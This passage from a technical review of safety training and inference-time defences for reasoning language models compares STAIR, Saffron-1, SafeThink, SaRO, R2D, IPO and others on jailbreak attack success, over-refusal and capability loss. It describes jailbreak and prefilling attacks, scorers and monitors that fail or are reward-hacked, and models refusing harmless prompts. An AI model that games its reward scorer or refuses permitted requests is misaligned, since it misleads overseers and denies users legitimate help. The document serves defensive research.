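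Preference training does not seem to be the underlying cause of the problem. In the same study, RealSafe-R1, which used only supervised training, did even worse, answering 51.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. A model trained with ReSA-SFT, Cao and colleagues' own supervised method, answered 97.2%. ReSA-SFT trains the model to summarise the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and then reply. More than half of its training prompts are harmless, and 29,000 of these harmless prompts imitate the style of a jailbreak.

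ReSA-SFT also beat STAIR on safety in its developers' own tests. Across plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak, Llama Guard rated 90.5% of ReSA-SFT's responses safe, compared with 82.0% of STAIR's. On TAP, an attack absent from ReSA's training data, the figures were 85.0% and 69.3%. The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. With the HarmBench classifier, the overall averages were 95.8% for ReSA-SFT and 94.6% for STAIR. On PAIR prompts adapted to each model, Llama Guard rated 42.2% of STAIR's responses safe, while the HarmBench classifier rated 87.9% of them safe.

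STAIR does better at preserving the base model's abilities. Its Llama model scored 49.6% on MATH500, against the base model's 50.6%, and 63.4% on the coding test HumanEval, against 65.9%. It improved on the general knowledge test MMLU, from 69.1% to 71.1%. Its average over the three tests was 61.4%, close to the base model's 61.9% and slightly above ReSA-SFT's 59.8%.

### Self-grading and short traces

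STAIR trains a model on its own safety ratings. If the model fails to recognise a kind of harm, it will rate the harmful answers as safe and then be trained to produce more of them. Averaging over many rollouts reduces random errors in the ratings, but not consistent ones. The word-based rule for refusals suggests that the researchers found at least some of the ratings unreliable.

Self-grading can work well under other conditions. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), when a model with 1.4 billion parameters chose among its own responses, its choices were safe 98.2% of the time, compared with 99.4% for a judge about 86 times larger. That model had been trained specifically as a judge, whereas STAIR only prompts its model to rate answers. The training had to balance safe and unsafe verdicts to prevent the model's judgement from collapsing.

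Other developers have kept the step-level pairs and replaced the grader. *ARMOR* (2025) uses GPT-4o to score each step against a known correct answer, with separate scores for identifying the jailbreak strategy, the user's real intent and the safety of the request. *PRISM* (2025), which adapts the tree search to models that also process images, likewise uses GPT-4o to score the safety of each step. It passes helpfulness rewards back through the tree but not safety rewards, so a step that correctly identifies a danger keeps its safety score even if a later step fails to account for it. In STAIR, the later mistake would lower the earlier step's value. Unlike STAIR, both methods rely on an outside judge. *COMPASS* (2026) applies step-level DPO to search agents and builds its pairs at the first point where the agent's behaviour becomes risky.

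It is less clear how well the recipe would transfer to large reasoning models, because STAIR's responses are short. After three rounds, the Llama model's responses averaged 320 tokens on StrongREJECT prompts and 608 on AlpacaEval, counting both trace and answer. A distilled R1 model's trace can run to thousands of tokens and has no markers dividing it into steps. The search would need another way to choose branching points, and each of its 200 iterations would take much more compute.

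The reasoning tests are also too easy to reveal much about the safety tax. Both base models already solved more than 85% of GSM8K. MATH500 is harder, but a Llama model that solves half of it has no long-trace reasoning ability to lose. Huang and colleagues measured large losses in a model trained specifically for reasoning, on tests that included AIME and GPQA, a case that neither STAIR nor its later reruns cover.

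## Safety reward models that guide search at inference

STAIR's preference training changes the policy, but a developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use more computation on each request. The model produces several candidate responses, and a reward model picks the one to return. Because sampling is random, a model that complies with a jailbreak prompt in one sample may refuse it in the next, so choosing among samples can make answers safer. STAIR tests this approach with a reward model trained on its search trees. Later work has tried to reduce the computation the search requires or to do without a reward model.

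### Best-of-N and beam search

The simplest method, best-of-N, samples $N$ full responses and returns the one with the highest score. Beam search scores partial responses. At each step, it samples several continuations of each partial response, scores them all, and keeps a fixed number of the best. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a model's possible responses as a tree and calls methods that score full responses leaf-level scaling and methods that score partial responses prefix-level scaling.

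Beam search can abandon a harmful line of reasoning early, whereas best-of-N generates every response in full. But beam search needs a process reward model (PRM), which can judge incomplete responses, and its mistakes are harder to undo. If it prunes a partial response that would have ended in a good refusal, it cannot recover that refusal later.

### STAIR's process reward model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on the step values from STAIR's search trees. They sampled pairs of partial solutions at the same depth in a tree and treated the higher-valued one as better. Unlike the pairs for step-level DPO, the two need not share their earlier steps. This suits beam search, which often compares partial solutions that diverged several steps earlier.

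To build the PRM, the researchers took the policy from the last training round and replaced its output layer with one that gives a single score. Write $r_\phi(x, s)$ for the score of a partial solution $s$ to prompt $x$, and $s^w$ and $s^l$ for the better and worse members of a pair. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the reward models of ordinary human-feedback training:

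$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, s^w) - r_\phi(x, s^l)\big)\big].$$

The loss on the pair is about 0.13 if the PRM scores the better solution 2 points higher than the worse one, and about 2.13 if it scores the better solution 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is enough for search.

Best-of-N has to compare finished answers of different lengths, such as one with four steps and one with six. Pairs at the same depth don't cover this case, so the researchers added pairs of complete solutions to the training data.

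Best-of-N and beam search guided by the PRM each raised the StrongREJECT score of STAIR's third-round Llama model by about 0.06 and its AlpacaEval win rate by more than 3 points. For comparison, the third round of preference training had added 0.083 on StrongREJECT. Best-of-8 generates about eight times as much text as a single response, as does a beam search that keeps two partial solutions and samples four next steps for each.

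With beam search, the average StrongREJECT score on the two jailbreaks, PAIR and PAP-Misrepresentation, rose from 0.880 to 0.939. Most of the improvement must have come from PAIR. The model already scored 0.968 on PAP-Misrepresentation, so even if that score became perfect, the PAIR score must have risen from 0.792 to at least 0.878. The paper compares the 0.939 average with 0.936 for Claude 3.5, the strongest commercial model it tested, and 0.377 for GPT-4o. This comparison is now of historical interest, because it covered only two jailbreaks, the lead over Claude 3.5 was 0.003, and newer models have replaced the commercial ones tested.

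The rise on AlpacaEval is some evidence that the PRM doesn't simply favour refusals. But the PRM was trained on values derived from the model's own ratings, so it probably misses the same problems the policy does.

### Saffron-1 and the cost of scoring

STAIR's compute estimate counts generated steps but not the work of scoring them. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFFRON-1* that tree search is inefficient for safety because of this scoring. Their group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released the method in June 2025.

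Suppose a beam search keeps 4 partial responses and considers 10 possible next tokens for each. A PRM gives one score per call, so the search needs 40 calls for every token it adds, or about 1,280 for a response of 32 tokens. Best-of-4 needs 4 calls, one for each finished response.

The researchers measured the effect with Llama 3 8B as the policy and Llama Guard 3 1B as the reward model. Llama Guard scored both unfinished and complete responses. The attack forces the model to continue from a compliant opening. At about 90 trillion operations per response, the attack succeeded roughly 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against MCTS.

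Increasing the number of continuations per partial response in beam search from two to four reduced attack success from 78.1% to 56.2% but raised computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Looking two steps further ahead in MCTS reduced attack success from 90.6% to 87.5%. All four rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that this test used 32 prompts and that the MCTS improvement was a difference of one prompt.

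This seems to conflict with STAIR, where beam search did about as well as best-of-N. The difference in accounting explains some of the discrepancy. STAIR's search also scores once per reasoning step, which is roughly a paragraph, whereas these searches score far more often.

Saffron-1 reduces the number of calls by changing what the reward model outputs. An ordinary PRM reads a sequence $s$ plus one candidate token $a$ and returns a single score $R(sa)$. Saffron-1's multifurcation reward model reads only $s$ and returns a vector $M_\theta(s)$ with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, trained so that

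$$M_\theta(s)_a \approx R(sa).$$

One call therefore scores every possible next token, which reduces the 40 calls per token in the example above to four. The search is a form of beam search. For each partial response, it considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the policy, so the text stays coherent, and then keeps the continuations with the highest predicted scores.

Computing the true score of every possible next token for training would bring back the original cost. Qiu and colleagues instead took existing conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, and had Llama Guard score every prefix. This gave 4 million token-level scores. At each position, the training loss applies only to the token that actually came next:

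$$\big(M_\theta(s_{<j})_{s_j} - R(s_{\le j})\big)^2.$$

The other entries in the vector get no direct target at that position, so the model has to learn them from other examples. For tokens that never occur in the data, part of the predicted score stays at its arbitrary starting value, so the search gives them a score of $-\infty$ and never chooses them. Most predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's real scores, which ranged from −10 to 10. Saffron-1 also stores the intermediate computations for shared openings only once, which saves time and memory.

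The main test gave every method the same computing budget and limited responses to 32 tokens. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better:

| Method | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.897 | 0.660 |
| MCTS | 0.794 | 0.435 |
| Beam search with a PRM | 0.758 | 0.415 |
| Best-of-N | 0.582 | 0.285 |
| Saffron-1 | 0.409 | 0.175 |

Best-of-N accounts for much of the improvement over no defence, and Saffron-1 improves results by a further 17 points on Harmful HEx-PHI and 11 on Ai2 Refusals. Saffron-1 lowers the attack success rate to about 0.4 with 60 trillion operations, while the best alternative needs about 190 trillion. Widening the search reduces attack success on Harmful HEx-PHI with diminishing returns, from 0.558 with 8 partial responses to 0.382 with 32 and 0.336 with 64.

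These results are weak evidence about reasoning models, because Llama 3 8B doesn't write a long reasoning trace and 32 tokens is barely enough for a refusal and a sentence of explanation. The researchers checked response quality by comparing examples on harmful prompts, where Saffron-1's refusals were more varied than those of a model trained against this attack. Those examples can't show whether Saffron-1 also refuses harmless prompts. The reward model also works only with policies that use the same tokenizer, since its output has one entry for each token in the vocabulary.

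### Choosing the sample least like the base model

In mathematics, a developer can sample many solutions and return the most common final answer without using a reward model. There is no obvious equivalent in safety, because two good refusals may share no wording. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) proposes choosing among responses with a signal from inside the model.

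One study examined the open version of deliberative alignment, in which a student model learns from a stronger model's safety traces. It paired seven reasoning models as teachers with six Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as students, for 42 combinations. The prompts came from the 41,000-example set behind STAR-1, and Llama Guard filtered the traces before SFT.

The students still gave unsafe answers, but often inconsistently. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer in a single sample got safe ones more than half the time. Selecting among samples could therefore avoid many of the unsafe answers, if the researchers could tell which samples were safe.

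Their hypothesis was that unsafe answers are remnants of the base model, meaning the student before safety training. To test it, they ran each prompt and response through both versions of the student and compared the internal activations at the final token. Let $h_{\text{FT}}$ be the activation vector in the trained student and $h_{\text{base}}$ the vector at the same layer of the base model. Their similarity is

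$$\frac{h_{\text{FT}} \cdot h_{\text{base}}}{\|h_{\text{FT}}\|\,\|h_{\text{base}}\|}.$$

Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity, so the method samples eight responses and returns the one with the lowest similarity. The main results use layer 12 for every model.

The researchers compared this rule with two others. One selects the response on which the trained student's token probabilities differ most from the base model's, measured by average KL divergence. The other selects the response in which the student is most confident, a method that works well in mathematics. The table gives the average relative reduction in attack success compared with a single sample, and the average relative loss in accuracy on GSM8K and on part of MMLU. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts shared online. A negative number in the first three columns means attacks succeeded more often.

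| Stage and selection rule | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | GSM8K loss | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, highest confidence | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% | −6.0% | 5.8% |
| SFT, largest KL divergence | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| SFT, lowest similarity | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| GRPO, highest confidence | −54.2% | −93.5% | −146.4% | −8.8% | 1.3% |
| GRPO, largest KL divergence | −14.2% | −11.4% | 24.8% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
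| GRPO, lowest similarity | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% |

A relative reduction of 28.2% would lower an attack success rate of 50% to about 36%. Choosing the most confident response makes the model much less safe.

The similarity rule still improves safety after GRPO. The researchers trained the SFT students for one epoch of GRPO, with Llama Guard as the reward and no KL penalty, then applied the same rule. The safety gain was smaller than before on DAN and larger on the other two benchmarks. The KL rule made the models less safe on two of the three. Reinforcement learning therefore did not remove all of the inconsistency that selection exploits. But each gain is a percentage relative to its own stage's starting point, so these results don't show whether eight samples from the SFT model are safer than one from the GRPO model.

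The similarity rule has a clear advantage over most methods in this literature because it doesn't use Llama Guard, which also judged the safety benchmarks. Its gains therefore can't come from fitting that classifier. The effect of GRPO is hard to interpret because the policy trained to satisfy the same classifier that judged the benchmarks.

Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss in general ability as minimal, but the relative losses of 7.6% and 11.4% are larger than the entire safety tax of many recipes. Some loss is expected, because a response can resemble the base model's for good reasons, such as correct knowledge. Choosing the best layer separately for each model and benchmark turns the losses into gains and raises the reduction on StrongREJECT to 56.3% after SFT, but this choice uses the test results, and the researchers present it as an upper bound. Some of the averages may also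 be noisy. Choosing a response at random should not change attack success, yet after GRPO it appears to increase it by 25% on WildJailbreak, unless that figure is a misprint.

The rule did almost nothing against PAIR. Attack success on one Llama student fell from 68% to 66%, and on a Qwen student it stayed at 18%. The rule also had little effect on models with ordinary instruction tuning, where reductions at layer 12 ranged from −0.5% to 2.3%. The rule seems to detect something specific to students that learned to reason from a teacher.

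### When there is no safe sample

Selection can't return a response that the policy never produces. If each sample is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $N$ samples include at least one safe response is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and eight samples, this is $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$. In the other 66% of cases, even a perfect scorer has only unsafe responses to choose from. Reaching a 90% chance would take 45 samples. (The same shortage stalls GRPO.)

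Selection helps only on prompts where a model's responses are sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe, so the model's average safety rate doesn't show how much selection can help. Suppose two models each give safe responses half the time. The first gives a safe response with probability $p = 0.5$ on every prompt, so eight samples almost always include a safe one. The second is always safe on half the prompts and never safe on the rest, so selection doesn't help. Pathmanathan and Huang's student models resembled the first model on many prompts, which helps explain why selection worked.

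Strong jailbreaks can prevent search from finding a safe enough next step. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this on three reasoning models that process images as well as text. Partway through the reasoning trace, they sampled up to 20 possible next steps and kept the one that a safety reward model scored highest. Even with 20 candidates, the best step scored below their safety threshold.

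SafeThink uses a reward model to score the reasoning trace after each step. If the score falls below a threshold, the method changes what the model is likely to write by inserting the words "Wait, think safely" and sampling the step again. With this phrase in place, as few as two candidates were enough to cross the threshold. Attack success on one image-based jailbreak benchmark fell from 69.1% to 5.7% for R1-Onevision, and intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, went from 65.2% to 65.0%. The researchers chose the phrase using 500 held-out examples from the same four benchmarks they used for evaluation, so the method may work less well on unfamiliar attacks.

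It is uncertain whether longer reasoning gives a reward model more opportunities for selection. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a small trained classifier could largely predict whether a reasoning model would refuse, using the model's internal state before any visible thinking. If the decision is mostly settled by then, many sampled traces will lead to the same one. The inference-time defences in that study either had little effect or reduced attack success but increased over-refusal.

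### When the scorer is wrong

The scorer may choose an unsafe response even when safe ones are available, and taking more samples can make this more likely. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common design in which a safety guard first rejects responses it classifies as unsafe and a reward model then picks the most helpful of the rest. A few unsafe responses will get past the guard. If the reward model scores some of them higher than any safe response, a larger sample increases the chance of finding and returning one.

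In a simple limiting case, 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the guard and outscore every safe response. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe response 63% of the time, and best-of-500 does so 99% of the time. This can happen even when the guard's average accuracy is very high, because the result depends on how the reward model ranks the guard's rare mistakes.

The effect in real models was smaller and depended on the reward model. The researchers sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the selected responses. The share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256 under the Beaver reward model, but fell to 6.8% under Skywork. Both runs used the same samples and guard decisions, so the difference must come from how the reward models ranked the responses.

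Wachi and colleagues also tested a more cautious selection rule that limits how strongly the choice can concentrate on high-scoring samples. It reduced the problem with Beaver, but with Skywork and 256 samples it did slightly worse than plain best-of-N (8.7% unsafe against 6.8%). Their theory covers only independent samples, not beam search. They suggest that search could amplify a guard's mistakes more because it steers towards high scores at every step, but they did not test this.

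Best-of-N can still work well when the policy and scorers are good. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) used separate reward and cost models to select among ten responses from a safety-trained policy. The selected responses were safe over 90% of the time, compared with 60% for an earlier method. When the reward and cost models contain errors, however, increasing $N$ indefinitely may no longer lead to the best response, according to the same paper.

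Scorers also make the opposite mistake and reject harmless responses. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that filtering with Llama Guard refused almost all harmful prompts but raised over-refusal to about 34.5% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look risky. The paper's own method, which combines beam search with guidance from a second, safety-trained model, refused 22.3% of those prompts. However, it also refused fewer harmful prompts than Llama Guard filtering (79.6% on HarmBench) and took about five times as long as ordinary generation.

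### Long reasoning traces

All these difficulties grow with the length of the trace. If a reasoning model writes 4,000 tokens per trace, best-of-8 generates about 32,000 tokens for each request, including harmless ones. Beam search could reduce this number by stopping bad traces early, but only if the PRM can recognise them.

No established counterpart to STAIR's PRM seems to exist yet for traces of this length. Work in 2026 has mostly used step-by-step safety scores for monitoring or training. *SFCoT* (2026) scores each step of a trace, lets safe steps pass, stops generation at clearly unsafe ones, and checks borderline ones by scoring several paraphrases. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) prompts a separate model to monitor the trace as the policy writes it. This monitor located the faulty step up to 87% of the time, well ahead of the best PRMs in the comparison, although the paper's definition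 of unsafe reasoning covers more than harmful content. Either scorer could in principle guide a search, but both are currently used to interrupt a single trace. Sun and colleagues and *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) score the trace as part of a reinforcement learning reward.

Suitable training data is beginning to appear. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels harmful behaviour sentence by sentence in reasoning traces and argues for reward models that score individual steps. It examined seven prompts on which two models' answers had received different safety labels. On two of them, the model with the safer answer had the larger share of harmful reasoning steps. This sample is very small, but it shows how scoring only the answer could select a response with a worse trace. The detectors in the study did better with broad categories of harm than with the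 fine distinctions in the labels.

A PRM for long traces would have to distinguish a step that plans harm from one that describes harm in order to refuse. If it confuses them, beam search will prune the reasoning that safety training is meant to teach. The PRM would also need to ignore superficial cues. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained against mathematical PRMs reached almost perfect scores while their real accuracy stagnated, and 43% of the gain in reward came from style. Search optimizes against the PRM less strongly than training does, but a safety PRM could similarly reward a trace for sounding careful.

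Even a reliable PRM would protect a system only if its operator runs the search. Anyone who downloads an open model can skip the search and generate a single response, and the policy's safety then depends only on its training. Qiu and colleagues therefore limit their method to closed models.

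## Preference pairs built from corrected reasoning in SaRO, R2D and IPO

STAIR uses tree search to find which reasoning steps lead to bad answers. Three other recipes from 2025 create contrasts without a search by correcting or labelling an existing trace. SaRO adds safety reflections to harmful traces and marks those with early reflections as preferred. Reasoning-to-Defend (R2D) trains the model to label each step and contrasts the right label with the wrong one. Intervened Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the step at which the model starts to comply.

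An invented example shows how the pairs differ. Someone asks how to read a flatmate's email without her knowing, and the model reasons in three steps:

- **A:** "The user wants to read a flatmate's email in secret."
- **B:** "I should work out the easiest way to get her password."
- **C:** "People often reuse passwords, so I will start there."

It then gives instructions. A safety-minded step, **R**, might be "She has not agreed to this, so I should not help." The recipes would build these pairs:

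| Recipe | Shared context | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaRO, outcome pair | Request | A separate trace ending in a refusal | A, B, C, instructions |
| SaRO, process pair | Request, A | R, refusal | B, C, R, refusal |
| R2D | Request, A, B | The label "unsafe" | The label "safe" |
| IPO | Request, A | R, new reasoning, refusal | B, C, instructions |

### SaRO and early reflection

*SaRO* (Mou, Luo et al., 2025) trains base models that had no earlier safety training, mainly Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The warm start is SFT on reasoning traces and answers that GPT-4o wrote for about 8,000 general instructions and 2,500 safety-related ones. Each trace rephrases the request, checks it against safety policies and reflects on the result.

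The preference data starts from only 580 harmful prompts in BeaverTails, a dataset with human-labelled safe and unsafe responses. For the outcome pairs, GPT-4o wrote reasoning that led to the safe responses, and an unaligned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote reasoning that led to the unsafe ones. For the process pairs, GPT-4o split the harmful reasoning into steps and wrote a safety reflection for each step. This produced several versions of the same trace, which the researchers ranked solely by how early the reflection came, earliest first. Every version with a reflection ends in the safe response.

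Training applies DPO to the outcome pairs and then to the process pairs, with some general helpfulness pairs mixed in. The loss is the ordinary one for whole responses, but it acts differently on the two kinds of pair. If both responses in a process pair open with the same steps $p$ and continue with $w$ and $l$, the quantity inside the DPO loss becomes

$$s_\theta(p,w) - s_\theta(p,l) = s_\theta(w \mid p) - s_\theta(l \mid p),$$

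because the shared steps contribute the same amount to both sides. The contrast therefore begins where the traces part, as it does in STAIR, but runs to the end of the response instead of covering a single step.

A possible side effect is that the loss makes late reflection less likely, because the rejected response also contains a reflection, only a later one. A model that has already started badly needs that late reflection. Pairs that rank a late reflection above none would counteract this effect.

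The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak and PAIR, the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, and accuracy on 500 MATH problems. The "no traces" rows show SFT on safety answers without reasoning, followed by ordinary DPO.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | PAIR | XSTest refusals | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no traces | 36.2% | 69.6% | 8.9% | 12.8% |
| Llama, SaRO warm start | 23.4% | 35.2% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
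| Llama, plus outcome pairs | 17.4% | 33.4% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama, plus process pairs | 13.8% | 27.8% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen, no traces | 31.8% | 55.7% | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, SaRO warm start | 27.2% | 43.9% | 3.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen, plus outcome pairs | 20.8% | 33.8% | 4.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen, plus process pairs | 13.3% | 23.2% | 5.2% | 51.8% |

The preference stages cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by about 10 points on Llama and 14 on Qwen, beyond what the supervised stage achieved. Over-refusal hardly changed. The XSTest rates fit a set of 460 prompts, although the benchmark has 250 safe ones, so they are best compared only with each other. The mathematics scores also held up, but these models had little reasoning ability to lose, especially Llama. It is less certain that the process pairs caused the last change in each column, because they were added to the outcome pairs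 and the paper has no run with the same amount of extra training on more outcome pairs.

The evidence that the training changed the traces as intended is stronger. On 200 WildJailbreak prompts, the number of Llama traces with a reflection or self-correction rose from 122 after the warm start to 175 after the outcome pairs and 194 after the process pairs. The text of the trace also seems to make answers safer on its own. When Mou and colleagues gave an untrained base Llama harmful prompts together with traces from the warm-started model, its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 100% to 16.5%.

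Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has Meta's own safety training, was more robust to jailbreak attacks than the model trained with SaRO. Only 4.0% of WildJailbreak attacks and 6.0% of PAIR attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But it refused 15.9% of the XSTest prompts, about twice the SaRO model's rate.

### R2D and labels for each step

In *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025), Zhu, Yan and colleagues train a model to end each reasoning step with a label of safe, unsafe or rethink. A 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model wrote the training traces and initial labels, and Llama Guard then relabelled the steps. The data covers 52,000 everyday instructions and 520 harmful ones.

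R2D has no separate warm start. One training run combines SFT on the labelled traces with a second loss, contrastive pivot optimization (CPO). Write $s$ for the reasoning so far, $t^+$ for the correct label and $t^-$ for the opposite one. The CPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(t^+ \mid x,s) - \log \pi_\theta(t^- \mid x,s)\big) = -\log \frac{\pi_\theta(t^+ \mid x,s)}{\pi_\theta(t^+ \mid x,s) + \pi_\theta(t^- \mid x,s)}.$$

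The left side looks like DPO without a reference model. The right side, which follows from the definition of $\sigma$, is the standard loss for a classifier with two options. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3, the loss is $-\log(0.6/0.9) \approx 0.41$. SFT already raises the probability of the correct label, but the label is one token in a step that may have dozens, so CPO gives it extra weight. CPO's definition suits "safe" and "unsafe" better than "rethink", which has no obvious opposite.

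The researchers tested seven models against three sets of ready-made jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests. Averaged over all 21 combinations, the attack success rates were:

| Training | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| SFT on traces without labels | 20.0% |
| SFT on traces with labels | 14.5% |
| SFT on traces with labels, plus CPO | 7.0% |

Supervised traces account for most of the improvement. CPO halves the remaining attack success rate, but its effect varies widely between models. With PAIR prompts, it cut attack success from 27% to 4% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 29% to 24% on the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model.

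Zhu and colleagues also cut short the reasoning of three R2D-trained reasoning models, so that their responses averaged about 30 words. Attacks then succeeded 11% of the time on average, compared with 7% with full reasoning and 50% before training. Much of what R2D teaches must therefore be available to the models without a written trace, so their safety probably does not come mainly from checking each step as they go.

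The labels also give no protection when they are wrong. In one failure that the paper reproduces, the model writes a blog post on installing ransomware on cash machines and labels its opening passages safe. Results were weaker on HarmBench, where R2D reduced PAIR's success rate against Qwen2-7B from 47% to 20% but left it unchanged at 21% against Vicuna-13B.

R2D seems to cause little over-refusal. Compliance with safe XSTest prompts stayed close to its original level in the models tested, and Qwen2.5-14B's rate of full compliance rose by 4.8 points. The hundred-to-one ratio of everyday to harmful instructions probably helps. Scores on general knowledge and common-sense tests fell by at most about 4 points. None of those tests requires a long derivation, so they are weak evidence about the safety tax on a reasoning model.

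### IPO and the step where compliance begins

Zhang, Ding and colleagues, including several of STAIR's researchers, introduced IPO in September 2025 in *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*. IPO is meant for large reasoning models, which already write long traces and so don't need a warm start to learn the format. The method finds the step where a trace turns towards compliance, replaces it with a safety-focused step and continues the response from there. The corrected continuation becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one. The shared steps cancel under a DPO loss, as they do in SaRO's process pairs.

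Here the failure comes from the model being trained, which is an advantage over SaRO. SaRO's harmful reasoning comes from a different and much larger model, so it may go wrong in ways that the model being trained never would.

*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared IPO with supervised training on STAR-1 and with plain GRPO. The GRPO and IPO runs drew on the same prompts, while the supervised run used STAR-1's 1,000 examples. The HarmBench classifier judged the trace and answer together. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

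| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks | XSTest compliance | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 62.3% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 SFT | 21.3% | 90.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 38.5% | 95.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, IPO | 16.9% | 89.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 70.9% | 97.6% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 SFT | 21.8% | 74.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 31.4% | 95.0% | 41.6% |
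| Qwen3-1.7B, IPO | 20.7% | 93.6% | 40.9% |
| Distilled R1 1.5B, untrained | 68.7% | 96.0% | 31.2% |
| Distilled R1 1.5B, STAR-1 SFT | 49.4% | 77.8% | 30.7% |
| Distilled R1 1.5B, GRPO | 42.5% | 95.2% | 30.6% |
| Distilled R1 1.5B, IPO | 18.2% | 82.4% | 30.6% |

IPO resisted jailbreaks best in this group on all three models, and GRPO refused the fewest harmless requests. Compared with STAR-1, a supervised recipe, IPO improved most clearly on over-refusal in the smallest Qwen model, where it matched STAR-1 on safety and complied with almost 20 percentage points more of the safe prompts. On the 8-billion-parameter model, IPO and STAR-1 scored similarly on every measure. All three methods lowered MMLU-Pro scores by a point or two.

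This comparison doesn't settle how well GRPO works in general. The GRPO baseline used a simple reward of 1 or −1, and the untrained version of each model acted as its own judge, whereas IPO uses a stronger external model. Wei and colleagues were also testing their own method, RAPO, which adds a reward to GRPO for safety reasoning that is as thorough as the request requires. RAPO reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to between 5.6% and 15.8%.

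IPO did worse against adaptive attacks. PAIR succeeded against the IPO version of Qwen3-1.7B 40% of the time, compared with 23% for the STAR-1 version. On the distilled R1 model, PAIR succeeded less often against IPO than against STAR-1 (42% versus 55%), while TAP succeeded slightly more often (29% versus 26%).

One possible reason is that a single corrective step has little effect in a long trace about a complicated request. In another test of Qwen3-1.7B, safety-related sentences made up 24.8% of the trace when the model refused the hardest jailbreaks and 6.4% when those attacks succeeded. The refusal could be what raises the share, though, since a model that is already going to refuse has less to write about besides safety.

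### What the signals teach

SaRO's outcome pairs train the model to prefer the better of two complete responses. They don't mark which part of the rejected response was at fault, and 580 prompts provide few examples from which the model could learn this. SaRO's process pairs narrow the fault to the timing of the model's reflection.

R2D's signal is the most precise of the three and by far the easiest to produce, because a safety guard can label a step without anyone writing a better one. The CPO loss trains the model to recognise a bad step, but it does not apply to the text that follows an "unsafe" label, so the model learns how to change course only from the supervised examples.

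IPO directly trains the model to change course. In the email example, it makes the model more likely to consider the flatmate's consent at the step where it would otherwise have started working on her password. A person or model must first locate that step correctly. It is obvious in this example, but a long trace that drifts towards harm over several pages may have no single step to replace.

Comparing whole responses has another weakness in reasoning models, because a safe answer can follow a harmful reasoning trace. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, found this combination in 25.2% of the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model's responses to StrongREJECT. Their method, SaLT-DPO, uses scores instead of corrections. It samples five responses from the model, has GPT-4o-mini score each trace and each answer separately from 1 to 5, and makes the higher-scoring traces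 and answers more likely.

Across three safety benchmarks, SaLT-DPO reduced that model's unsafe traces from 72.5% to 7.0% and its unsafe answers from 59.9% to 1.1%. Supervised training on STAR-1 left 29.0% of traces and 10.7% of answers unsafe. Training on the traces also made the model more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of its response. These attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time without the trace part of the loss and 1.7% of the time with the full method.

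The gain came with more over-refusal. Compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 95.6% to 74.4%, still above STAR-1's 65.2%. It would have fallen to 37.2% without the KL penalty that Yun and colleagues apply to harmless examples to keep the policy close to the original model. Average accuracy on four tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding rose from 52.2% to 57.2%. On Qwen3-8B, compliance fell by less than two points.

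### Pairs that stop matching the policy

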